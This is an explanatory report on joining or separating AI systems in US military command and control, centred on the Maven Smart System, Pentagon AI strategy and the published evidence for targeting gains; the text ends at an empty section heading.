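# Integrating or Separating AI Across Military Command and Control

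## What are integration and compartmentalization in military command and control?

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs military forces. The US Department of Defense defines it as the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces under that commander. *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the means as personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the direction by which a commander conveys decisions and intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides the subject into two questions, who commands forces and how. AI mostly changes how forces are commanded,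 though many of the arguments about it concern who commands them.

In military command and control (C2), integration means joining functions through shared data, models, applications, infrastructure or authority. Compartmentalization means keeping functions, data or suppliers apart to limit access and contain errors and damage. Every large military does both at once, and armed forces are now joining C2 functions that used to run on separate software. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform built by the data company Palantir, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

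### A strike across separate systems

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher, parked beside a warehouse. Nobody planned for this target, so it falls under what the US military calls dynamic targeting. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides this work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

An analyst watching the drone video finds the truck. Staff then have to fix it, which means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. They point a second sensor at it, perhaps a radar satellite whose images arrive on another terminal in another format. The analyst compares the two sources and decides that the truck is a launcher. A specialist then uses a separate measuring tool to work out coordinates precise enough for a guided weapon, and someone types them into a message. Meanwhile, a sensor has to stay on the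 truck. If the truck drives off and the sensor loses it, the staff go back a step or two.

The "target" step can take the longest. Staff check the location against a no-strike list of hospitals, religious buildings and other protected sites, and against a second list of places that need special permission to strike. One program estimates what a given bomb would do to the truck, and another estimates the harm to people and buildings nearby. A judge advocate, or military lawyer, reviews the proposal against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the operation's own limits on force, and then advises the commander, who makes the decision.

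Supply also matters here, although it has no step of its own. The staff need an aircraft within range that carries the right bomb and enough fuel, and using it may leave another mission short. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) how this worked at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Planners collected information from the operations staff, collected more from the logistics staff, and combined the two in documents and slide decks to see whether a plan was feasible.

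Then an authorized officer approves the strike, and the order goes to the pilot, who has to receive and understand it. Afterwards, sensors observe the site again, and analysts judge whether the attack worked or needs repeating.

GAO uses the military's nickname for this, the "swivel chair" model, in which analysts take data from several displays and type it by hand into another system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May 2026 that analysts had been "swiveling between eight disconnected screens" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how an Army corps developed MSS, found inefficiency and opportunities for error throughout the manual process, from collecting the data to granting permission.

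### The same strike on one screen

The same staff could instead share one platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses public demonstrations and company documents to piece together how MSS handles such a case. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognize objects in images, puts a yellow box around the truck in the live video, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. Radar images and intercepted signals appear on the same map. When the user selects the truck, the software proposes aircraft and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen.

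If the platform is fully integrated, it attaches the no-strike list, the estimate of civilian harm and the bomb stocks to the same record. The lawyer opens the same file as the analyst, and the request moves to the approving officer without anyone rewriting it. The lawyer still has to form a judgment, and the officer still has to approve the request. This kind of software is decision support, meaning it finds, ranks or proposes options that a person then approves or rejects.

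Joining the systems saves time and prevents typing errors, because nobody has to retype the coordinates. But each retyping also gave another person a chance to notice a wrong number. If the first record in the joined system places the truck at the wrong building, the bomb calculation, the harm estimate and the legal review will all start from that error. Their results will be consistent, and a hurried officer could easily mistake that consistency for confirmation.

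The shared screen can also reveal errors that the old arrangement hid. If one database lists the warehouse as storage and another lists it as a clinic, a map that draws on both can show the conflict to whoever is about to approve the strike, provided someone built the map to compare the entries. Two offices with separate databases might never discover the conflict.

### Five things to join or keep apart

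Integration is a matter of degree. CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a brief on earlier attempts to connect the services, calls interoperability "not a binary variable" and argues that the right amount depends on its benefits and drawbacks. There are also at least five different things a military can integrate, and it can make a different choice about each.

Data is the most familiar thing to integrate or compartmentalize. The Pentagon's War Data Platform is meant to be what Stanley calls the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. In the reform that created it, one office brought operational data together on the new platform and kept financial management and audit separate in Advana, the department's older data environment.

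Models are the trained programs that recognize a launcher in a picture or answer a question in plain English. The organization that runs the screen doesn't have to supply them. According to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced computer-vision models for Maven from 2022 until a reorganization in March 2026, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the platform's licenses and managed its text functions. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) covers that office's change from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office. Two headquarters could share a map and consult different models. They could also rely on the same model without ever seeing each other's data. They would then look separate on an organization chart but be open to the same blind spot.

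The application is the software people use. US European Command turned MSS into a tool called the Decision Advantage Environment to replace its older common operational picture, the shared map of where everyone is. The Army is connecting its own units through a different system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 runs on Lattice, a platform from the weapons company Anduril, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). An officer in an Army unit could reasonably consider NGC2 integrated, even if it looks separate to an officer using MSS at a joint headquarters.

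The software depends on computers, networks and electric power. Stanley described plans for three tiers of computing. National centers would draw 100 megawatts or more, regional centers 10 or more, and portable units up to one megawatt. The portable units are supposed to work on trucks and ships with no outside connection. If that succeeds, forces could use common software without all depending on the same computing center.

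Of these, authority depends least on technology. Hundreds of people can see the same launcher on a shared display, but only some of them may order an attack on it. Under the U.S. Air Force doctrine, the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, can delegate decisions on urgent targets to the air commander, who can delegate them further. Certain sensitive targets may need approval from someone above the joint force commander. The doctrine also expects subordinates to keep acting on the commander's intent when communications fail, an approach known as mission command. These arrangements don't have to change when displays are merged, but they might. The Congressional Research Service reported that analysts had asked who would make decisions across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, since commanders have traditionally received authority one domain at a time.

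Real systems mix these choices. MSS is a single application, but Probasco notes that it can restrict data and change how the data is displayed according to a user's role or clearance, a feature that helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise.

### Why the systems were separate

Military networks were compartmentalized partly because each service paid for its own equipment. The Army, Navy and Air Force organize, train and equip forces, and the eleven combatant commands, such as Central Command, direct those forces in operations. Each service therefore bought equipment for its own needs and built its own tactical network. As a result, according to the Congressional Research Service, Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force.

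The Pentagon already tried to fix this in the early 2000s, when it pursued "network-centric warfare" and put an office under the defense secretary in charge of the effort. That office could issue policies and weigh in at reviews, but the services kept control of the budgets. The CSIS brief on battle networks cites this as one of several reasons the goals for 2020 were not met on time. The planners had also relied on immature technology and issued requirements too vague for programs to follow.

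The way weapons are developed also contributes to compartmentalization. A program office's job is to make one radar or one missile perform well, and GAO found that the Pentagon had largely put the performance of individual systems ahead of connections between them. Contractors added proprietary designs, and sensors came with custom data formats.

Secrecy is different from these because people chose it as a protection. C2 data can reveal where friendly forces are or how a spy agency learned something, so the government classifies it at several levels and may confine each level to certain networks. Additional labels prohibit sharing with foreigners. Officials told GAO that a database critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States carries a label that excludes all non-Americans. A lack of agreements between allies can also limit sharing. The United States may share data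 with both Australia and Japan, but those two cannot join the same data-sharing environment unless they have an agreement with each other.

It seems useful to distinguish deliberate barriers from accidental ones when debating whether to remove them. A classification rule has a purpose that people can weigh against its drawbacks. An incompatible file format, which nobody adopted for security, can keep out an ally as effectively as an enemy. It may still slow an intruder, so its effects are worth checking before it is removed, but this is a weak reason to keep it.

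Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the current American attempt to connect all this. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 and added "Combined" in 2023 to include allies. CJADC2 is a concept that guides many purchases rather than a single product. The Pentagon often compares it to Uber, according to the Congressional Research Service. Uber's software uses the positions of riders and drivers to find the best match, and CJADC2 would similarly match targets with weapons. The ambition has since shrunk a little. The early slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. CDAO officials also said the department would not have a single data repository. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that by August 2026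 the plan was a "network of networks" with MSS emerging as its user interface, though its sources still described the deployments as fragmented. Even so, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data.

### Two worries

Security officials have long followed the principle of "need to know", which requires a person to have both a clearance and a job-related need for a secret before seeing it. The rule assumes that whoever guards the information can tell in advance who will need it. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, argued for the opposite principle, "need to share", because agencies had held separate pieces of information that they did not combine.

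"Need to share" responds to the worry that information exists but never reaches the person who needs it. In the hypothetical strike, someone in another office knows that the warehouse is a clinic. GAO found that milder forms of this problem are common. Officials described overly restrictive classification as a significant hindrance and said that labels can be hard to change even when they were too strict from the start.

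The need-to-know rule addresses a different worry, that damage will reach everyone. Traditionally, the worry was a spy or leaker who could read too much. Shared AI systems add failures that don't involve a spy or leaker. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a supplier. For example, if a vision model mistakes a common farm truck for a launcher, every headquarters using that model will tend to make the same mistake. In a cascading failure, a failure in one part causes failures in others that depend on it. If the shared map goes down, for example, the strike planners stop work, and the tanker crews who wait for their requests have nothing to act on.

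The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese and Russian strategies that aim to paralyze an opponent's command systems without having to destroy its forces. The Pentagon cites this threat as a reason to connect every service's sensors to one network, so that an enemy could no longer cripple a force by knocking out a single key sensor. The argument is right about sensors, but it holds only while the network works, so the network itself may become a single point of failure.

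The CSIS brief on battle networks proposes designing for that case, with a network that could break into smaller ones under attack and reconnect when it can, so that users lose some capability but not all of it. The brief's example is GPS, which needs 24 satellites for continuous global coverage and usually has 30 to 32 in operation. Many receivers can also use the European, Russian or Japanese equivalents, so they would keep working if every GPS satellite failed.

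## How did Project Maven become a shared command platform?

Project Maven began in 2017 to spare intelligence analysts from watching drone video. They typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for small anomalies, Stanley told Congress. Maven's engineers thought a computer-vision model could screen the footage first and alert an analyst to anything of interest. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in a memo of April 26, 2017, and it started with $70 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Such a model learns from examples, so people first had to label objects in many images by hand. They had labeled 150,000 images by December 2017 and expected to reach a million the next month, according to another version of that article.

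The project's founding director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, already knew Palantir several years before he proposed using AI on drone video. In 2011 he helped US forces in Afghanistan start using the company's data platform, which had 250 users within eight weeks, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. By combining data from different sources, the platform showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

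In Stanley's telling, the drone-video models worked, but analysts still had to move the results between screens and slide decks. Maven's engineers therefore joined military units to study how the units made decisions. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps was especially important. Probasco describes how the corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop MSS with technology companies.

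### The Google dispute

Google supplied image-recognition software to Maven in its first year. After employees learned of the work in early 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They expected the work to damage public trust in Google and its ability to hire, and argued that the company could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer.

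Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The Pentagon described it similarly. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon and would complement a human operator. But the encyclopedia article also quotes him as saying that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which is hard to reconcile with a purely non-offensive purpose.

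The employees had already argued in their letter that although Greene's assurances ruled out a few direct uses, the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once Google had delivered it.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles ruling out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it would keep working with the military in other areas. Work, who had left the Pentagon, thought the company had created a moral hazard by turning away its own country's military while running an AI center in China whose research he expected the Chinese military to use. Palantir took over as Maven's main industry partner.

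Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, in August 2026. CSIS also lists Google among the companies that have agreed to provide AI on classified networks.

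Human review, one of the limits described in 2018, is still official policy. Analysts confirm or reject the software's labels, and the Pentagon says commanders make every decision. But "non-offensive" no longer describes Maven, because MSS recommends weapons, lets a user order a strike from the same screen, and, officials say, helped hit thousands of targets in Iran. Palantir built that platform, so Google's statement about its own software may have been accurate at the time. Still, the employees predicted the project's direction better than Google did. A critic of the protest could fairly add that Google's withdrawal did not change that direction.

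### How MSS works now

CSIS distinguishes Maven from MSS, though people often use the names interchangeably. Maven is the wider Pentagon program, which includes the target-recognition models. MSS is the platform where people see and use those models' output, along with much else.

The Maven Smart System (MSS) starts with data feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 distinct sources in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The feeds can include written documents as well as sensor data. Maven's target-recognition system is one of the feeds, so a detection can reach MSS already labeled. Palantir has also shown MSS taking in detections from other companies' AI systems.

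All of this appears on the shared map, where users can switch types of data on and off. A detection then enters a workflow, a set sequence of tasks that passes from one person to the next. Stanley demonstrated this step in March 2026 with what he called "left click, right click, left click". DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the rest of his demonstration, from proposing courses of action to carrying out the chosen one.

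CSIS does not explain how the algorithm that ranks aircraft for a strike weights time, distance and fuel. The weighting matters because a tired officer will probably focus most on the top of the list. An algorithm weighted toward speed could rank a different aircraft first than one weighted toward saving fuel or scarce bombs.

The newest layer consists of large language models, which are trained on very broad collections of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. MSS accesses them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organization's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff who don't write code build functions that run on a language model. Another feature supports foreign disclosure, the slow process of deciding which intelligence an ally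 may see. It tracks requests, includes a library of the relevant policies, and automatically sends approved products to partner networks.

Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. These outputs are harder to check than a box drawn around a truck in a video. An analyst can check the box by looking at what is inside it, but checking a claimed pattern across thousands of detections would require going back through many of them.

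Much of what CSIS knows about this layer comes from unpublished Palantir documents and company demonstrations, one of which showed features that Palantir was still planning in 2023. These sources are better evidence of what the company offers than of what a headquarters uses day to day. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model behind these tools, but by September 2026 the Pentagon was close to moving all classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

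### Moves between offices and the Feinberg memo

Maven started under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary. In 2022 the Biden administration divided most of it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the handover was slow and that an official blamed Congress.

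Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ended this division of MSS in a memo dated March 9, 2026. He gave the CDAO 30 days to take over the platform and ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so its managers no longer have to look for money each year. One of Feinberg's aims was to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, and he asked for a plan that might place MSS permanently in a new CJADC2 office.

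One of the memo's almost two dozen instructions moved every MSS contract to an existing Army agreement. Another made the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate the authorizing official for MSS and its commercial cloud, a role NGA had held. An authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system on military networks. The same directorate was helping to steer the transition and could change its deadlines if a task threatened to delay delivery to troops. Having one office responsible for both speed and security should make disagreements quicker to settle, but it leaves fewer people outside the program who can refuse to accept a risk. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left "a lot of flaws" in security, but did not cite a specific one.

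Probasco thought that becoming a program of record would push the services to organize training and maintenance, which they had neglected. But she also believed that Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and that it would not have done so if it had gained that status earlier. NGA had already made its own Maven work a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release. Manson read Feinberg's memo as leaving that program unchanged, so NGA may still be supplying detections to a platform it no longer administers.

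It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its September deadline, and it does not appear to have announced that it did. Eight days before the fiscal year ended, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. In *Palantir Technologies*, an article for investors, Prior (2026) stated on October 8 that the department had designated MSS a program of record, but gave no date or document and may have been describing the March memo. On November 24, Vincent again mentioned only the directive. The Pentagon had, however, requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for MSS and a related system called the Joint Fires Network.

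It was also unclear by then who ran the program. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who the MSS director was, and an anonymous source said Army Col. Molly Solsbury, whose appointment had become public in August, no longer held the job.

### The January strategy and Agent Network

Feinberg's memo followed a broader order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated January 9, 2026. In that order, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects" and told the armed forces to become "AI-first."

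The strategy's section on data is probably the most important part for anyone deciding what to keep separate. Hegseth authorized the CDAO to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the undersecretary for research and engineering. The strategy keeps a version of the need-to-know test, since users still need a clearance and a purpose, but the data's owner must now also justify withholding it.

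Hegseth treated other barriers the same way. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. The newest AI models are supposed to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He did not estimate either risk in the memo. One order does favor separation, or at least the ability to separate later. Programs must document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help, and must make parts replaceable.

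Agent Network is the second of the seven projects. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and data sources. Hegseth's strategy described agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon launched the project in June 2026 with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for MSS and on software from Lumbra, a smaller company whose product coordinates agents.

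According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department said Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promised rigorous testing.

The stated limit matters because a person has to choose before anything happens, but the agents still influence which options that person sees. In this design, they do much of the work of picking out a few developments from a very large flow of reports. A commander can reject an option on the screen but can't easily choose one that the agents never presented. In earlier versions of Maven, software pointed out objects and people worked out what to do about them. Agent Network would have software do part of the work of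 deciding how to respond, too.

### From targets to budgets

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and wanted to see how far the Pentagon would turn MSS into a command and control platform. By September 2026 it had partly moved in that direction. Croxton reported that Stanley said the department was adding supply chains, budgets and force readiness to a tool that had begun by linking intelligence with operations. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed a 90-day picture of their munitions. According to Harper, Stanley told a conference that the military was good at tactical uses of data but not at connecting them to logistics and procurement, and that he wanted to track supplies from before the government owns them.

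Some of these connections already exist. Stanley mentioned in May testimony two-way data sharing with GATES, which tracks military air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patient evacuations. The War Data Platform team set up those links during the war. The Marine Corps has also ordered its units to use a new app for situation reports, their routine updates to headquarters, and will house it in MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs*. A planner who wants to know how many bombs are left, or a unit that has to file a report, now has reason to depend on the platform that also handles targets.

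The number of users grew along with the functions. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, intended for thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, when the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every combatant command was using it by March 2026. James Mazol, a senior research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and linked the increase to the war.

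The official user figures are hard to reconcile. In May, Stanley gave a total of more than 50,000, roughly Mazol's figure for January, but he also described a fourfold increase in users. That increase may refer to a smaller group, such as people working on Central Command's operations. None of the totals distinguishes people who plan strikes on MSS every day from those who log in once a month. This distinction will matter more as accounts become easier to get. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that authorized personnel at every level of the Marine commands covered by a new license have been able to get accounts since October 1.

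MSS is widely used, but US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world, described it to DefenseScoop as one of several tools the command relies on.

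## What does integration gain, and how strong is the evidence?

The Pentagon defends the spread of MSS mainly by citing the speed and volume of targeting in the war with Iran, which it calls Operation Epic Fury. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the "question now is not whether it works" but how to extend this way of fighting to more than three million users. Several published figures support his confidence, but they measure different things and few have a clear baseline.

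| Claimed gain | Who reported it | Compared with | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, from interviews and a visit to an exercise | The US cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war | People in the cell |
| Ten times as many targets in 24 hours | US Central Command, to GAO | The command's own earlier capacity | Targets it could identify and act on |
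| More than 1,000 targets in the Iran war's first 24 hours, a tenfold increase | CSIS | What "was possible" before MSS | Targets struck |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, quoted by Harper | No baseline | Targets struck |
| Targeting cut "from days into seconds" | Stanley | Iraq and Afghanistan, in general terms | Time, with no stated start or finish |
| Synchronizing targets cut from weeks to hours | Stanley | No stated period | Time, in Central Command's region |
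| Targeting five times faster with language models | An unnamed intelligence official, cited by CSIS | Targeting with computer vision alone | Speed, with no units |

Most of these numbers come from people who run or use the software. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, is the main outside source, and she relied heavily on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors.

### Scarlet Dragon

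The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS. The corps worked in 90-day cycles and progressed from basic simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco and her team did their interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

The 2003 cell is a high standard, since many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history. But the cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who could hide and shoot back, while the corps matched it in exercises. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so she doesn't explain whether "match" refers to the number of targets, the time spent on each or something else.

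The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers at the exercises, and at least 21 companies helped develop the software. If the 2003 figure includes people whose work a contractor or a distant agency now does, part of the saving is a transfer of labor. Still, the difference is a hundredfold, so even if the true number for the new cell were 200 people, it would be a tenth the size of the old one.

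The figures from a real operation are more modest. Officials told GAO that the corps's targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation, and that they believed more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day, about 90 times as many. Army leaders have an even higher goal for firing units of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision if only one person worked on each.

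Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco also found that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is good evidence that trained people can catch a failing model, but weaker evidence that they would catch one when working at a pace of 72 seconds per decision.

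### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

Over 38 days, 13,000 targets comes to about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average. Staffs can spend months before a war preparing a list of targets, so the first day's total probably reflects the length of that list and the number of aircraft and missiles available as much as the speed of the software. The average may be a better guide to what the staff could sustain, although it also depends on how many worthwhile targets remained.

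Three accounts report a tenfold gain. Central Command reported its figure to GAO before the war and credited data-sharing tools from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which the Pentagon's AI office runs about every three months on working networks with live data. CSIS credits MSS, without naming an earlier campaign for comparison. The unnamed official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase and language models with a further fivefold increase. All three accounts could easily describe the same gain, so multiplying the three tenfold figures would be a mistake.

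Stanley's two claims about time are also hard to reconcile. If staff still need hours to synchronize targets across the region, "seconds" can't describe the whole path from detection to strike. Legal review alone should take longer than that. "Seconds" more likely describes one step, such as getting a list of available aircraft after selecting a target.

The war changed much more than the software. Stanley reported an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption along with the fourfold increase in users, and he credited this growth with the drop from weeks to hours. His teams added new sources of intercepted signals and met Central Command's requests for commercial data within a day. The forces in the region presumably also had more bombs and aircraft than in peacetime. A larger staff with better data and more weapons would have struck more targets even on the old eight screens. Separating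 these effects would require comparing similar headquarters with and without the shared platform, and a commander probably wouldn't agree to that during a war.

### The Air Force's experiments

The Air Force has come closest to a controlled comparison. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build tools for one part of battle management. The organizers compare crews working alone with crews or software using those tools.

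In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, crews had to choose a weapon for a target they had already identified. Six companies and one military team took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. It was about as accurate as those crews.

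Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than an officer could read. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though the organizers thought a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90%. At 70%, a set of 6,000 would include 1,800 invalid options. The number of options therefore matters less than whether the software puts a good one at the top. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with an official's more measured account a few days later.

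DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time they had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

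These are the most impressive quality figures in the public record, but the comparison favored the software in several ways. It set the best of several tools against typical human performance. The best crew may have done much better than 48%, and the worst tool much worse than 97%. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, listed other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but the organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, electronic warfare and other domains. Participants worked under time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, and often forgot parts of the 20 or so pages of background they had to absorb. The organizers simulated weather by hand, announcing airfield closures and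 delays.

The winning company had also prepared its data unusually well. Ohlund said it had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This may be the most useful finding for the case for integration, because it suggests that much of the gain came from putting scattered information into a common form before timing began. A headquarters whose databases still conflict might not get the same result from the same tool.

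None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund. DASH 3 tested one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in developing an executable plan. Saving 18 minutes on that step helps only if delays at other steps don't cancel the gain.

In May 2026 the Air Force tried joining steps together in an event called MASH. Tools from different companies identified objects, matched them with weapons or other responses, and generated courses of action. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may have come from a week's practice. Ohlund said early trends matched the previous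 experiments but analysis was still under way.

MASH suggests that functions can be connected without relying on a single supplier, since the companies' tools worked together while remaining separate products. The Air Force held another DASH event later that summer, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload but gives no results for speed or accuracy.

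### The Army's desert trial

The Army tested its own system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), on a much larger scale. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gathered at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from July 20 to 29, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a force-on-force trial, in which an opposing force tries to beat the unit under test. The division had practiced in May under cyber and electronic attacks modeled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

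Army officials called the July trial a success and declared the system ready for more units. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, was more restrained, calling NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and saying the division would spend the next year refining how it fights with the system (Military Times, 2026). Some hardware performed poorly in the heat, and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that parts of the system might not move forward.

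The U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, a press release on the trial, credits NGC2 with letting soldiers attack more targets in less time. The Army does not appear to have published the times, the error rates or a comparison with a division on the older network. An earlier claim, reported in The Washington Times (2025), included a rough baseline. According to that claim, making sure that the airspace, ground troops and weapon were ready for a strike used to take up to 20 minutes and took a small fraction of that with NGC2.

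The desert trial was more realistic than DASH, because the division had to keep its equipment running against an opponent in harsh conditions. Its published results are much vaguer, though. They support the claim that a division can fight with NGC2, but they don't show how much better it fights.

The Army is installing the system in stages. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that III Armored Corps is receiving two of the four layers, the communications links and the computing equipment. The shared data and the applications will come later. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was due to start receiving all four layers in October.

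### Logistics

There is less public evidence for gains in logistics. GAO describes one success from the GIDE events, in which the AI office connected two large data systems. Central Command's planners, who used to combine the information by hand, could then see supply problems while drafting a plan and adjust it immediately. Some other commands have also adopted the tool. GAO reports that users could assess logistics with "greater speed and precision", but does not say how many hours they saved or how many unworkable plans they caught in time.

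Either number would be valuable, because faster targeting makes supply harder. At the average rate of the Iran campaign, a 90-day war would involve about 31,000 targets and a 180-day war about 62,000. In September 2026, Stanley himself asked whether the department had the supply chains to sustain such a conflict over months or years, and Harper quotes him as calling this "a challenge that we are actually attacking right now". A force that can find and approve targets faster than it can replace its bombs will run out of bombs sooner, unless the same data helps its commander decide which targets not to strike.

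### The GAO audit

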